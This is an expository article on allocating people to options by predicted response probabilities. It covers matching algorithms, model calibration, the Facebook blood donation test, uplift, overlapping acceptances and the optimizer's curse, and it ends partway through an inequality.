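# Using predicted response probabilities as edge weights in allocation, and the risk of optimising over noisy estimates

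## Predicted responses, graphs and allocations

Allocation by predicted response assigns people to options in two steps. First, a statistical model estimates how likely each person is to respond to each option, for example by giving blood, finding work or clicking on an advertisement. An optimisation algorithm then selects the set of pairings whose estimates add up to the highest total, within limits on how many people each option can take. Colini Baldeschi, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2026), in *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings*, call this pattern "predict-then-optimize" and describe it as the standard design for large matching systems. Versions of it assign donors to hospitals, refugees to regions, volunteers to trips and advertisements to viewers.

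The weak point of using predicted response probabilities as edge weights is that the allocation step optimises over noisy estimates. An estimate can be high because the true probability is high or because the model erred upwards, and maximising the total favours both. The selected pairings therefore tend to include a disproportionate number of overestimates. As a result, the chosen allocation looks better than it is, and occasionally it is worse than an alternative that was available.

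### The assignment problem

A bipartite graph can represent this situation. It has two groups of points, people and options, and edges that run only between the groups. An edge means that the pairing is possible, so a donor who lives far from a hospital, or has the wrong blood type for its request, may have no edge to it. Each edge has a weight, which here is the probability that the person responds if given that option. Each point also has a capacity, the maximum number of its edges that an allocation may use. *Matching Algorithms for Blood Donation* (McElfresh, Kroer and colleagues, 2021) represents Facebook's notifications to blood donors in this way, with at most one notification per donor at a time and no limit on how many donors are notified about the same hospital. When every point has a capacity of one, the allocation is a matching.

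Write wᵢⱼ for the weight of the edge between person i and option j, and cⱼ for the capacity of option j. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the allocation uses that edge and 0 if it does not. The assignment problem is then:

maximise Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, summed over all edges,

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every person i, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ cⱼ for every option j.

If the weights are true response probabilities, the sum is the expected number of responses, even when people's responses are correlated, because expectations add. This assumes no interference between pairs. Hazard and Kitagawa (2025), in *Who With Whom?*, spell out the assumption for an employment office that pairs job seekers with caseworkers. A job seeker's chance of finding work with a particular caseworker cannot depend on how the office has paired everybody else. That is often a fair approximation, though it would fail if two job seekers were after the same vacancy.

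A small case shows why the problem needs an algorithm at all. Two donors have these probabilities of responding, and each hospital takes one donor:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 6% | 5% |
| Donor B | 5% | 2% |

The best matching sends donor A to hospital 2 and donor B to hospital 1, for 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 expected responses. Hospital 1 is the better option and A is the more responsive donor, but matching them leaves B with hospital 2 and lowers the total to 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. A loses one percentage point by moving to hospital 2, whereas B would lose three. The best matching depends on how these losses compare and hardly at all on how high the probabilities are. If B were ten points more likely to respond at both hospitals, the best matching would stay the same.

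*The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* (Kuhn, 1955) introduced the classic exact method. It uses what Kuhn called a budget, which gives an amount to every person and every option so that, for each pair, the two amounts add up to at least the pair's weight. A matching uses each person and each option at most once, so its total weight can't exceed the budget's total.

In the example, we start by allotting 6 percentage points to A and 5 to B, the weights of their best options, and nothing to the hospitals, which gives a budget of 11. Only the pairings A with hospital 1 and B with hospital 1 have weights equal to their combined allotments, and hospital 1 has a single place. We therefore take one point from each donor and allot one point to hospital 1, which lowers the budget to 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. The weight of A's pairing with hospital 2 now also equals its combined allotment, so we can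 match A with hospital 2 and B with hospital 1. This matching has a total weight of 10, and no matching can exceed the budget, so we know it is optimal without checking any others.

The proof matters because n people and n options allow n! matchings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ when n is 20. The number of steps in the Hungarian method grows only as n³, as *Random Proposals* (2026) notes in its survey of algorithms. That is roughly a billion steps for a thousand people and a thousand options. Hazard and Kitagawa consider a problem of that size, with a million variables, challenging even for modern general-purpose linear programming solvers. With larger capacities the problem becomes one of minimum-cost flow, in which units travel from people to options along edges with limits and costs. Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, solve it exactly in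 time that grows barely faster than the number of edges. They also point out that when the capacities are whole numbers, some optimal solution is in whole numbers too, so no donor has to be split between options. Haeupler, Jiang and Saranurak (2026), in *Combinatorial Minimum Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time on Dense Graphs*, use the older approach of improving a solution path by path, and come close to the best possible speed on dense graphs, where most people have an edge to most options.

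A greedy shortcut repeatedly takes the heaviest edge that still fits. *Random Proposals* gives its guarantee as half the optimum. In the two-donor example, the greedy rule pairs A with hospital 1 and ends at 0.08, four fifths of the optimum. Exact methods are so fast that there is seldom much reason to accept that loss when all the people and options are known at the start.

### What a response model outputs, and how to judge it

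Kuhn opens with the words "Assuming that numerical scores are available". In allocation by predicted response, these scores come from a response model. The model takes what the system has on record about a person and an option, such as age, distance and past responses, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. This number estimates a conditional probability, the share of all pairings with the same recorded features in which the person would respond. Analysts never observe this probability. They see only whether the person responded, and either outcome is compatible with a prediction of 6%, so they have to judge a model over many cases. They commonly look at three properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

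The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks people. It is the probability that the model gives a higher number to a randomly chosen person who responded than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A model with no ranking ability scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, it can be high even when the probabilities are wrong. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, give the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC is 0.91 and would stay the same if all its probabilities were divided by 100, but the model would then advise against advanced surgery for a woman at extremely high risk.

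Predictions are calibrated if, among cases with a predicted probability of p, a fraction p respond. Mean calibration, a weaker condition, requires only that the average prediction equal the overall response rate.

Average error measures how far predictions lie from outcomes. A common choice is the Brier score, the mean of (prediction − outcome)², with the outcome coded as 1 or 0, so that lower is better. It mixes the other two properties. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the decomposition in a few lines of algebra:

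Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Each part is computed from cases grouped by their prediction. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's prediction and its actual response rate, so despite its name, lower is better, and perfect calibration makes it zero. Resolution is the variance of the response rates across groups, and is large when the model separates likely responders from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the overall response rate, and does not depend on the model. The idea goes back to Sanders in 1963. According to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), DeGroot and Fienberg later showed that every proper scoring rule splits into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to failing to tell cases apart. A scoring rule is proper if the true probabilities optimise it in expectation. Log loss, the usual training objective for response models,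 is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose that half of all offers have a true response probability of 6% and the other half 2%, so that 4% of people respond overall. Four models then compare as follows:

| Predictions for the two halves | AUC | Average prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% and 2% (the truth) | 0.63 | 4% | 0.0380 |
| 4% and 4% | 0.50 | 4% | 0.0384 |
| 7.5% and 2.5% | 0.63 | 5% | 0.0381 |
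| 12% and 4% | 0.63 | 8% | 0.0400 |

The model that predicts 4% for everybody is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank anyone. Doubling every true probability preserves the ranking but gives the worst average error in the table. The model whose predictions are a quarter too high is miscalibrated, yet it has a lower Brier score than the calibrated constant, a limitation of the score that *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* also points out. The differences between scores are also small. Uncertainty contributes 0.0384 to every score, so going from no information to all the available information improves the Brier score by about 1%, and a low average error is weak evidence of a useful model when responses are rare.

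The model behind McElfresh and colleagues' donor notifications was similarly uneven. Its average prediction of 3.43% was close to the observed rate, but its AUC was a modest 0.66.

Predictions that are right on average can still lead to very poor choices. Colini Baldeschi and colleagues give an example, simplified here with round numbers. Option 1 is always worth 1 and option 2 is always worth 10. A predictor is exactly right about option 1, but for option 2 it outputs 100 in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages to the correct 10. Choosing the option with the higher prediction means taking option 1 nine times in ten and earning 1.9 on average, while always taking option 2 would earn 10.

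Good ranking does not guarantee a good allocation either. In the two-donor example, if a model predicts 9% for donor A at hospital 1 and gets the other three weights right, the four pairings keep the same order and the AUC does not change. But the matching that sends A to hospital 1 now totals 11 points, against 10 for the other matching, so it is chosen. The AUC depends only on the order of the weights, and an error that preserves this order can still change which matching has the larger sum.

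### The plug-in allocation, optimism and regret

Write ŵ for the estimated weights and keep w for the true ones. The plug-in allocation, x̂, is the allocation that maximises Σ ŵᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, in other words the one that results from treating the predictions as if they were the truth. (Hazard and Kitagawa call this the plug-in approach.) Let x* be the allocation that maximises the true sum, Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ. Two quantities describe how far the plug-in allocation falls short:

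optimism = Σ ŵᵢⱼ x̂ᵢⱼ − Σ wᵢⱼ x̂ᵢⱼ

regret = Σ wᵢⱼ x*ᵢⱼ − Σ wᵢⱼ x̂ᵢⱼ

Optimism is the estimated value of the chosen allocation minus its true value. Economists and decision analysts call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Regret is the true value of the best allocation minus the true value of the chosen one. With the mistaken 9%, the plug-in allocation has an estimated value of 0.11 and a true value of 0.08, so the optimism is 0.03. The best allocation has a true value of 0.10, so the regret is 0.02.

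Regret and optimism can each occur without the other. If a model doubles all four probabilities, the plug-in allocation is still the right one, so the regret is zero, but its estimated value is 0.20 when the true value is 0.10. Conversely, a model might be correct about A at hospital 1 and B at hospital 2 but estimate 3% for A at hospital 2 and 4% for B at hospital 1. The plug-in allocation is then the inferior matching, with a regret of 0.02, but the estimate of that matching's value is exactly right. Optimism, unlike regret, can be negative in a single case, though there is a general reason why it tends to be positive on average.

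If ŵ equals w on every edge, both quantities are zero. Every allocation's estimated value then equals its true value, so whichever allocation maximises the estimated sum also maximises the true sum. No policy that uses the same recorded features can do better in expectation, because any such policy's expected value is the sum of the true conditional probabilities over the pairings it makes, and the plug-in allocation already makes that sum as large as the capacities allow. Colini Baldeschi and colleagues start from the fact that computing the best matching on the predicted weights is optimal with what they call the Bayes optimal predictor.

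The guarantee holds only relative to the recorded features. If the system recorded nothing about anybody, the true conditional probability would be a flat 4% for every pairing, and the optimal allocation would be no better than drawing lots. The guarantee also requires "true" to mean the probability of a response if the planner makes the pairing, which can differ from the response rate among people who were paired that way in the past. Hazard and Kitagawa rule out this difference by assuming that, among people with the same recorded features, past pairings were unrelated to unrecorded features.

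The difficulties of allocating by prediction all arise because models fitted to finite data do not meet the condition ŵ = w. Hazard and Kitagawa warn that the plug-in solution can be sensitive to estimation errors, since the optimum sits at a corner of the set of feasible allocations and a small change in the weights can move it to a different corner. For the two donors, an error of slightly more than two percentage points on one edge is enough to change which matching is chosen. The planner would not readily notice the mistake. If the donors respond independently, the better matching brings in nobody about 90% of the time and the worse one about 92%, and it would take some 1,700 trials of each before the expected gap between them reached two standard errors.

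## How a response model supplies the edge weights

In late 2019 Facebook ran a randomised test that used predicted response probabilities to decide which hospital or blood bank each donor heard about. McElfresh and colleagues published the model's main features, the rules for using its predictions and the counts from the test, so we can trace a prediction from the data to the edge weight and see what effect the weighting had. Even a correct response probability can be the wrong number to maximise if the person would have acted without the offer, or if several people respond to a request that needs only one.

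### The Facebook Blood Donation tool

Facebook launched its blood donation feature in India in 2017. By June 2021 it had extended the feature to 37 countries, according to Facebook's *Over 100 Million People Have Signed Up for Local Blood Donation Notifications* (2021). Users who sign up receive notifications about nearby places to give blood, which McElfresh and colleagues call recipients. These include hospitals and blood banks, which are always available, and blood drives and emergency requests, which are temporary. Health rules typically require at least eight weeks between donations, but most notifications don't lead to a donation, so the researchers consider it reasonable to notify users every 7 or 14 days.

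Facebook cannot observe whether anybody gives blood, so the researchers counted "meaningful actions" on the platform, such as setting a reminder to donate or calling a blood bank. This proxy misses donors who read the notification and walk to the hospital, and it counts people who set a reminder and forget about it as responders. The researchers left its validation to later work. As initial support, they cite a 2018 Facebook study with partner sites in India and Brazil, in which 20% of donors said that Facebook had influenced their decision to give. This is weak support because it does not connect any particular action on the platform with a donation.

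The edge weight is the predicted probability that a donor takes a meaningful action if notified about a given recipient. Maximising actions also maximises donations if the same fraction of actions leads to a donation for every pairing. If donors set reminders for distant hospitals as readily as for near ones but seldom make the longer journey, the weights will be too high for distant hospitals, however well the model predicts actions.

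Between 3% and 4% of notifications led to a meaningful action in the month the researchers examined, which covered hundreds of millions of notifications. The rate varied with several features:

| Comparison | Difference in action rate |
|---|---|
| People who use Facebook daily, against about weekly | 43% higher |
| People who joined Facebook within the last year, against earlier | 35% higher |
| Donors over 30, against under 30 | 22% higher |
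| Recipient less than 3 km away, against further | 20% higher |
| No notification in the past 60 days, against at least one | 12% higher |

To combine such features into one prediction, the researchers trained gradient boosted decision trees on past notifications. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the recipient is within 3 km, and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting builds the trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. This model had 120 trees, each with at most five questions in a row. It added only a tenth of each tree's correction, which makes it less likely to fit noise in the training data.

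The most important feature was whether the donor had recently taken a meaningful action, which accounted for 18% of the total importance. Age (8.5%), city (7.5%), number of Facebook friends (7.3%) and distance to the recipient (6.8%) followed. All of these except distance describe only the donor, so they are the same for every recipient. They help predict who will respond, but the system has to choose which recipient to show a given donor. They can affect that choice only in combination with features that vary by recipient, for instance if the trees predict that distance deters older donors more.

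The model's AUC of 0.66 is therefore only a limited guide to how well it can choose a recipient for a given donor. The AUC compares notifications across all donors, and much of the model's ability to rank them probably comes from differences in how active donors are. A model could have a much higher AUC and still fail to rank a donor's best recipient above the worst.

The other accuracy figures are not much more informative. The accurate average prediction shows only that the model is calibrated on average. The reported log loss is 0.45, but if 3.43% of people respond, predicting the average of 3.43% for everybody would score about 0.15, and lower is better. The researchers may have computed the loss on data in which responders were over-represented, a common practice when responses are rare. Otherwise, the individual probabilities would be less accurate than predicting the average for everybody.

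### From predictions to notifications

Recipients in the Facebook system have no capacity limit, so donors do not compete for them. The assignment problem therefore splits into a separate choice for each donor, and the Hungarian method is unnecessary. The policy that McElfresh and colleagues call Max matches each donor who is due a notification with the available recipient that has the highest predicted weight. If the notification dates are fixed and the weights are correct, no other policy achieves a higher total weight. The comparison policy, Rand, picks one of the donor's available recipients at random, which resembles what the tool did at the time.

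Max can leave a recipient with nothing even if donors are nearly as likely to respond to it as to the others. Suppose that 1,000 donors would each respond with probability 4.0% to a central hospital and 3.9% to a rural one. Max notifies all of them about the central hospital, for 40 expected actions. Dividing the donors equally would produce 39.5 expected actions, almost half of them for the rural hospital.

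To measure this effect, the researchers divide the total weight each recipient receives by the average it would receive under Rand. They call an allocation γ-proportional if no recipient's normalised total is less than γ times another's. A γ of 1 means that all recipients do equally well relative to Rand, and a γ of 0 allows some to receive nothing.

A third policy, AdaptMatch, is a lottery that trades total weight against proportionality. It uses the probability that each recipient will be available on each day to solve a linear program for the allocation with the highest expected weight among those that are γ-proportional in expectation. The solution sets the probability that each donor draws each recipient. If the drawn recipient is unavailable, the policy falls back on Rand with probability γ and on Max otherwise. With D options per donor, AdaptMatch may reach only 1/D of the best total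 weight in the worst case, so the case for using it rests on simulations.

The researchers simulated all three policies on Facebook data from 12 large cities. Each city had roughly 1,000 donors, 100 recipients and 100,000 edges, one for every pair within 15 km. Each donor received four notifications over 60 simulated days, and the response model supplied the edge weights. Rand always reached at least 90% of Max's total weight, and more than 95% in five cities. The researchers put the advantage of Max at a 5–10% increase in expected donations. McElfresh and colleagues had put it at 10–15% in a 2020 conference abstract.

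Max left some recipients without any notifications in most of the cities. The paper's results section reports two exceptions, which implies 10 of the 12 cities, but its discussion gives 11. AdaptMatch moved fairly smoothly between the extremes as γ changed, and in some cities it produced more weight than Rand while staying nearly proportional.

The choice of recipient mattered more in a further simulation with invented weights. The researchers placed donors and recipients in Jakarta, Istanbul, São Paulo and San Francisco according to population data. They gave each recipient a basic response probability between 1% and 8%, which fell exponentially with distance. Rand reached only 60–80% of the weight under Max, because the invented weights differ greatly among one donor's options. The real model's weights evidently differed much less.

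Both simulations use the same weights to choose the recipients and to score the choices. The predicted gain would be just as large if the differences between a donor's options were mostly prediction errors, so only a test with actual donors could confirm the gain.

### The randomised test

The test ran from 23 November to 17 December 2019. McElfresh and colleagues randomly divided donors between Rand and Max, notified each of them once every 14 days, and included only recipients that were always available. Donors with a single compatible recipient got the same notification under either policy, so any benefit had to come from those with at least two. The rates below follow from the published counts:

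| Options per donor | Policy | Notifications | Meaningful actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Rand | 420,230 | 15,551 | 3.70% |
| Two or more | Max | 412,387 | 16,054 | 3.89% |
| One | Rand | 215,544 | 10,534 | 4.89% |
| One | Max | 214,841 | 10,755 | 5.01% |

Among donors with a choice of recipient, Max raised the action rate by 0.19 percentage points over Rand, a relative gain of 5.2%. That is one more action per 520 notifications, or about 790 more in the whole test. If we treat the notifications as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the relative gain runs from about 3% to 7%. The researchers' day-by-day comparison also favoured Max by more than chance would explain.

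Donors with only one option are a useful check, because their rates should differ between the two groups only by chance. The rate was 2.4% higher in the Max group, a gap of 1.8 standard errors, which could well be due to chance. But the gap is in the same direction as the main result and almost half its size, so if the groups did differ slightly from the start, part of the 5% would not be due to the choice of recipient.

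Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives response rates of 4.7% and 4.8% for donors with a single option, which don't match its counts. It reports 1,359,980 notified donors, but its table lists only 1,263,002 notifications. Neither problem affects the comparison for donors with several options, whose published rates of 3.7% and 3.9% agree with the counts.

On balance, the test is good evidence that the predictions contained some usable information about which recipient suits which donor. The measured gain is at the bottom of the simulated range, though its confidence interval overlaps that range. The donors and recipients in the test also differed from those in the simulations. The researchers could not effectively measure how proportional the result was with their design.

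The researchers multiply the gain of 0.2 percentage points by the 85 million people registered in December 2020 to get about 170,000 more people taking action. But a third of the notifications in the test went to donors who had only one option and could not benefit. If the same share applies everywhere, a round of notifications would yield about 108,000 more actions, in line with the "around one hundred thousand" in the paper's abstract.

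Maryland Today's *Optimizing Facebook Notifications Pumped Up Blood Donations* attributed about 75,000 more donations to the algorithm, or 5% of the 1.5 million people notified. However, the 5% was a relative increase in a rate of 3.7%, and it measured actions on Facebook rather than donations. The table supports about 790 more actions and does not show how many more donations there were.

A journal version of the paper appeared in 2023. The tool continued to spread after the test. The New Zealand Blood Service, for example, announced that it was launching the tool with Meta (formerly Facebook). It is unclear whether Max ever became the tool's standard policy.

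### Response and uplift

Everybody in the 2019 test received notifications, so the action rates include people who would have set a reminder or called a blood bank anyway. The difference between the two groups' rates is still the causal effect of replacing Rand with Max, but neither rate measures the effect of sending a notification rather than none. That effect is the uplift, the response probability with the notification minus the probability without it.

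Suppose each of 1,000 people would respond with probability 10% if notified and 9% if not, and each of another 1,000 would respond with probability 5% if notified and 1% if not. There are 1,000 notifications to send.

| Who is notified | Responses among the notified | Responses among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The 10% group | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| The 5% group | 50 | 90 | 140 |

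A model of response probabilities leads to notifying the first group, which adds 10 responses, even though notifying the second group would add 40. The worse choice also looks twice as good on a dashboard that shows response rates among notified people. Improving the response model would not correct this, because its predictions of 10% for the first group and 5% for the second are already exact.

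The distinction between response probability and uplift matters less when everybody receives exactly one offer. Write bᵢ for the probability that person i responds without any offer. The uplift of an edge is then wᵢⱼ − bᵢ, and the total uplift of an allocation is the sum of its weights minus the sum of bᵢ over the people who receive an offer. If everybody receives one, the second sum is the same for all allocations, so the allocation with the most responses also has the most uplift. Max could therefore use response probabilities without harm, because it only chose a recipient for each donor and did not choose which donors to notify. If the number of notifications is limited, or the system also decides when to send them, the second sum can vary between allocations, and the one with the most responses may not have the most uplift.

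Two studies of blood donation on Facebook show how much response and uplift can differ in the field. *Promoting blood donation through social media* (Harrell, Simons and Clasen, 2022) measured the effect of Facebook's blood donation tool on actual donations in the United States. It used the tool's staggered launch in 2019 to compare places that already had the tool with places that did not yet, across 363 collection facilities. The tool increased donations by 0.55 per facility per day, or 4.0% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 8.0%). Donations from first-time donors rose by 0.15 per day, or 18.9% (4.7% to 33.1%).

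These figures imply that first-time donors made about 6% of donations without the tool but 27% of the additional ones. A system that targeted the people most likely to donate would tend to select regular donors, many of whom would have donated anyway. Both estimates are imprecise, and the study was not fully randomised. *Addressing Public Health Needs by Promoting Prosocial Behaviors Through Social Media* (Harrell, 2021), the study's entry in a trial registry, describes the launch order as only partly randomised by state, because Facebook had chosen some cities to go first for quality control and to help its partnership with the blood banks.

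The trial in *Boosting Blood Donations Through Facebook Engagement* separated people who had chosen to follow a blood bank's Facebook page from people randomly assigned to follow it. After two months, the voluntary followers had more positive attitudes to donating and a stronger intention to donate than the control group, but the assigned followers showed no such differences. Following the page is therefore a good predictor of intention to donate, but assigning people to follow it did not raise that intention.

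Neither study compares targeting by response with targeting by uplift. A direct comparison would randomly assign whole groups of people to one of the two rules and count the responses of everyone in each group, including those who received no offer. The blood donation studies show that response and uplift differ, but not how much a real system would gain by switching to uplift.

Uplift is a more relevant weight than response probability, but it is harder to estimate. Nobody is observed both with and without the same offer, so the planner needs comparable people who did not receive it, preferably chosen at random. The estimate is also a difference between two noisy numbers. In the first group of the example, observing 1,000 people with the offer gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points around the response probability of 10%. Adding 1,000 people without the offer gives an uplift estimate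 with a standard error of 1.3 points, although the true uplift is only one point. Uplift weights therefore contain much more noise relative to their size, and an allocation algorithm will select high values from these noisier estimates.

Uplift can also extend beyond the current offer. In the Facebook data, donors who had received a notification in the past 60 days were less likely to act on the next one. If this reflects fatigue, sending a notification reduces the response to later ones, and a weight based only on the immediate response leaves out that reduction.

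### Overlapping responses

Summing the weights gives the expected number of responses, but in some systems the planner wants something else. Food rescue organisations collect surplus food from restaurants and other businesses and deliver it to groups that serve people in need. Volunteers do the driving. The organisation notifies some of them about each trip, and one acceptance is enough. Raman, Shi and Fang (2024), in *Global Rewards in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, model the value of notifying a set of volunteers as the probability that at least one of them accepts:

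1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), with the product taken over the notified volunteers.

Suppose there are two trips and four volunteers, who each accept with probability 50%, independently of one another. If all four hear about the same trip, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94. If two hear about each trip, each trip has a 75% chance of being covered, and the expected number of covered trips is 1.5. The edge weights sum to 2.0 under both plans, so an algorithm that maximises the sum ranks them equally.

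Maximising the sum of acceptance probabilities can send every volunteer to the same trip because of a tiny difference in probability. If each of four volunteers would accept trip 1 with probability 51% and trip 2 with probability 50%, the sum is highest when all four hear about trip 1. That plan covers 0.94 trips on average, while an even split would cover 1.51. The probabilities in this example are exact. The error comes from counting the second, third and fourth acceptances of the same trip as worth as much as the first.

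Notifying one more volunteer adds that volunteer's probability multiplied by the probability that everybody already notified declines. For trip 1 in the original example, successive volunteers add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. After the first volunteer, it is better to notify the next one about trip 2.

With a single trip and independent responses, notifying the likeliest volunteers maximises both the sum and the chance of an acceptance, so maximising the sum selects the right people even though it gives the wrong estimated value. With several trips, limiting notifications per trip is a crude remedy, though a limit of two would be ideal here. Correlated responses increase the overlap. If the four volunteers always made the same decision, perhaps because of the weather, notifying all of them about one trip would cover only 0.5 trips on average.

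If the planner can send K notifications, the set with the highest sum of probabilities achieves at least 1/K of the best possible probability of at least one acceptance. This is because the probability of at least one acceptance is at most the sum of the individual probabilities and at least the largest of them, which is at least the sum divided by K. Raman and colleagues prove the same bound for a more complicated problem, in which notifications also affect how engaged volunteers are later on. Their result holds as the number of volunteers grows large and under some technical conditions. The bound is weak when K is large. When K is 50, it guarantees only 2% of the best possible value.

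They also give a small example of a wrong choice, which we can read as selecting two of four reviewers for a paper. The first two both know topics 1, 2 and 3, the third knows topics 1 and 2, and the fourth knows topics 3 and 4. Adding up the topics each reviewer knows favours the first two, with a total of six, over the last two, with a total of four. However, the first two together cover only three topics, while the last two cover all four.

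For the food rescue problem, the standard approach calculates an index for each volunteer, roughly the largest penalty per notification at which notifying that person is still worthwhile, and notifies the K volunteers with the highest indices. Because each index is calculated separately, it doesn't account for who else has been chosen. Raman and colleagues tried replacing the response probability with a Shapley value, which averages a volunteer's contribution over the possible groups of others. This accounts for some overlap, but in the worst case the policy can still achieve only about 1/K of the optimum. Their policies that recalculate the values after each selection did better than the fixed indices on both synthetic and real food rescue data.

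Overlap also affects which areas get served. *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (Tang, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that completion rates under notification algorithms were almost 90% in areas such as the city centre and 40% in some outer suburbs. In the paper's data, the central region had 720 volunteers nearby, while the least favoured region had 85, who also lived further from their trips.

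Different acceptance rates can produce a gap of this kind. If each volunteer in the centre accepts with probability 5%, 45 notifications give a 90% chance that somebody takes the trip. If each suburban volunteer accepts with probability 1%, the same number gives a 36% chance. One more notification would raise the chance by 0.50 percentage points in the centre and 0.64 in the suburb, even though the suburban volunteer is only a fifth as likely to accept. Ranking by response probability would still send that notification to the centre. In this case, accounting for overlap makes the allocation both more effective and more equal.

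Tang and colleagues let the number of notifications vary by region, subject to an overall average. They prove that a policy with the same number for every region can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with varying numbers. Their proof uses a rare kind of trip that is worth far more than the others, so it is better to save all the notifications for it. Whether maximising the total protects the suburbs therefore depends on how quickly returns in the centre diminish.

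*Recommend-to-Match with Random Supply Rejections* (Liu, Liu and Qi, 2025) studies a similar problem in freight. A platform recommends each shipment to several drivers, waits for their answers and then assigns it to the most suitable driver who accepted. Each driver receives at most one recommendation. If uᵢⱼ is the value of having driver j carry shipment i, the platform wants to maximise the sum over shipments of the expected highest uᵢⱼ among the drivers who accept. The common shortcut replaces each uncertain acceptance with its probability pᵢⱼ and maximises the sum of pᵢⱼuᵢⱼ, which makes the problem linear.

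Liu and colleagues prove that direct assignment based on such a deterministic approximation can do arbitrarily badly. Assigning a shipment directly to one driver who accepts with probability 1% succeeds 1% of the time, while recommending it to 100 such drivers succeeds 63% of the time. With still lower probabilities and more drivers, the ratio between the two success rates has no upper limit. The linear sum can also err in the other direction, by concentrating recommendations on one shipment and ignoring the rest, as in the example of the four volunteers.

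If all drivers accept independently with the same probability p, an integer linear program can solve the problem exactly. The driver with the r-th highest value gets the shipment only if that driver accepts and the r − 1 better ones decline. This has probability p(1 − p)ʳ⁻¹, so the program's coefficients are known in advance. For three drivers worth 100, 80 and 60 to the platform and a p of one half, the expected value is 50 + 20 + 7.5 = 77.5, whereas the linear sum, which multiplies every value by p, is 120.

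This no longer works when the probabilities are unequal, so Liu and colleagues use an approximation based on exponential functions. The probability that all recommended drivers decline is a product that can be written as exp(Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ln(1 − pᵢⱼ)), whose exponent is linear in the decisions xᵢⱼ. In experiments with synthetic and real freight data, their method came close to the optimal value and took over 90% less computing time than the benchmark methods.

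## Why the chosen allocation's estimated value is too high

Adding up response probabilities can misstate an allocation's value even when every probability is exact, as it did for the four volunteers. Estimating the probabilities adds a second error, which tends to be upward. An estimate is unbiased if it would be right on average over repeated samples of data. If every edge weight is unbiased, the estimated value of any allocation the planner fixed beforehand is unbiased too. But the plug-in allocation's estimated value is biased, because the errors in the weights also affected which allocation was chosen.

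### Ten equal hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals have the same true response rate of 4%, and a planner who does not know this estimates each rate by sending 100 notifications per hospital. The standard error of each estimate is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 100), or about 2 percentage points, so estimates of 2% and 6% are not unusual. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 7%. If the planner then sends 1,000 notifications for the hospital with the highest estimate, they will forecast about 70 responses but receive 40 on average.

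Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They showed that anybody who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed on average, even if no individual estimate is biased. Their first example has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of the three averages 0.85. The units don't matter, so for any three equally good options the expected disappointment is 85% of the standard error. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reprints their figures for larger numbers of options, which translate into response rates as follows:

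| Number of equal hospitals | Expected disappointment, in standard errors | Average highest estimate when the true rate is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.0% |

The last column assumes that the estimates are normally distributed, but counts of rare responses are skewed upwards. An exact calculation for ten hospitals gives 7.2%.

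### Oil leases and investment projects

Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to a 1971 paper on auctions of drilling rights by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Several companies estimate how much oil lies under the same tract, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner's estimate is usually too high.

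The bids varied enough for this to matter. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. It is less clear whether the winners lost money. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico and calculated an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied the same sales under different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, and found that the companies made profits. But they also calculated that 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. Thaler therefore separates two versions of the curse. In one the winner loses money, and in the milder one, which includes optimism in an allocation, the winner gets less than estimated.

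A planner uses one model to estimate the values of many options, unlike bidders in an auction, who each estimate the value of the same tract. Brown observed in 1974 that if a firm considers many investment projects and carries out a few, the chosen projects' revenues will tend to fall short of the projections, even if the projections are unbiased for the full set. Harrison and March generalised the point in 1984 under the name "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler adopted their term and proposed a Bayesian remedy. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, recalls that he, Rogard and Lu worked independently on a closely related problem and published a paper on decision trees in 2007.

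### The inequality for allocations

The same result holds when the options are whole allocations. Write V(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ for the true value of an allocation x, and V̂(x) = Σ ŵᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ for its estimated value. As before, x̂ is the plug-in allocation and x* is the best one. If every ŵᵢⱼ is unbiased, then

E[V̂(x̂)] ≥ V(x*) ≥ E[V(x̂)],

where E is the average over the samples of data that the planner might have drawn. On average, then, the estimated value of the chosen allocation is at least the true value of the best allocation, which is at least the true value of the chosen one.

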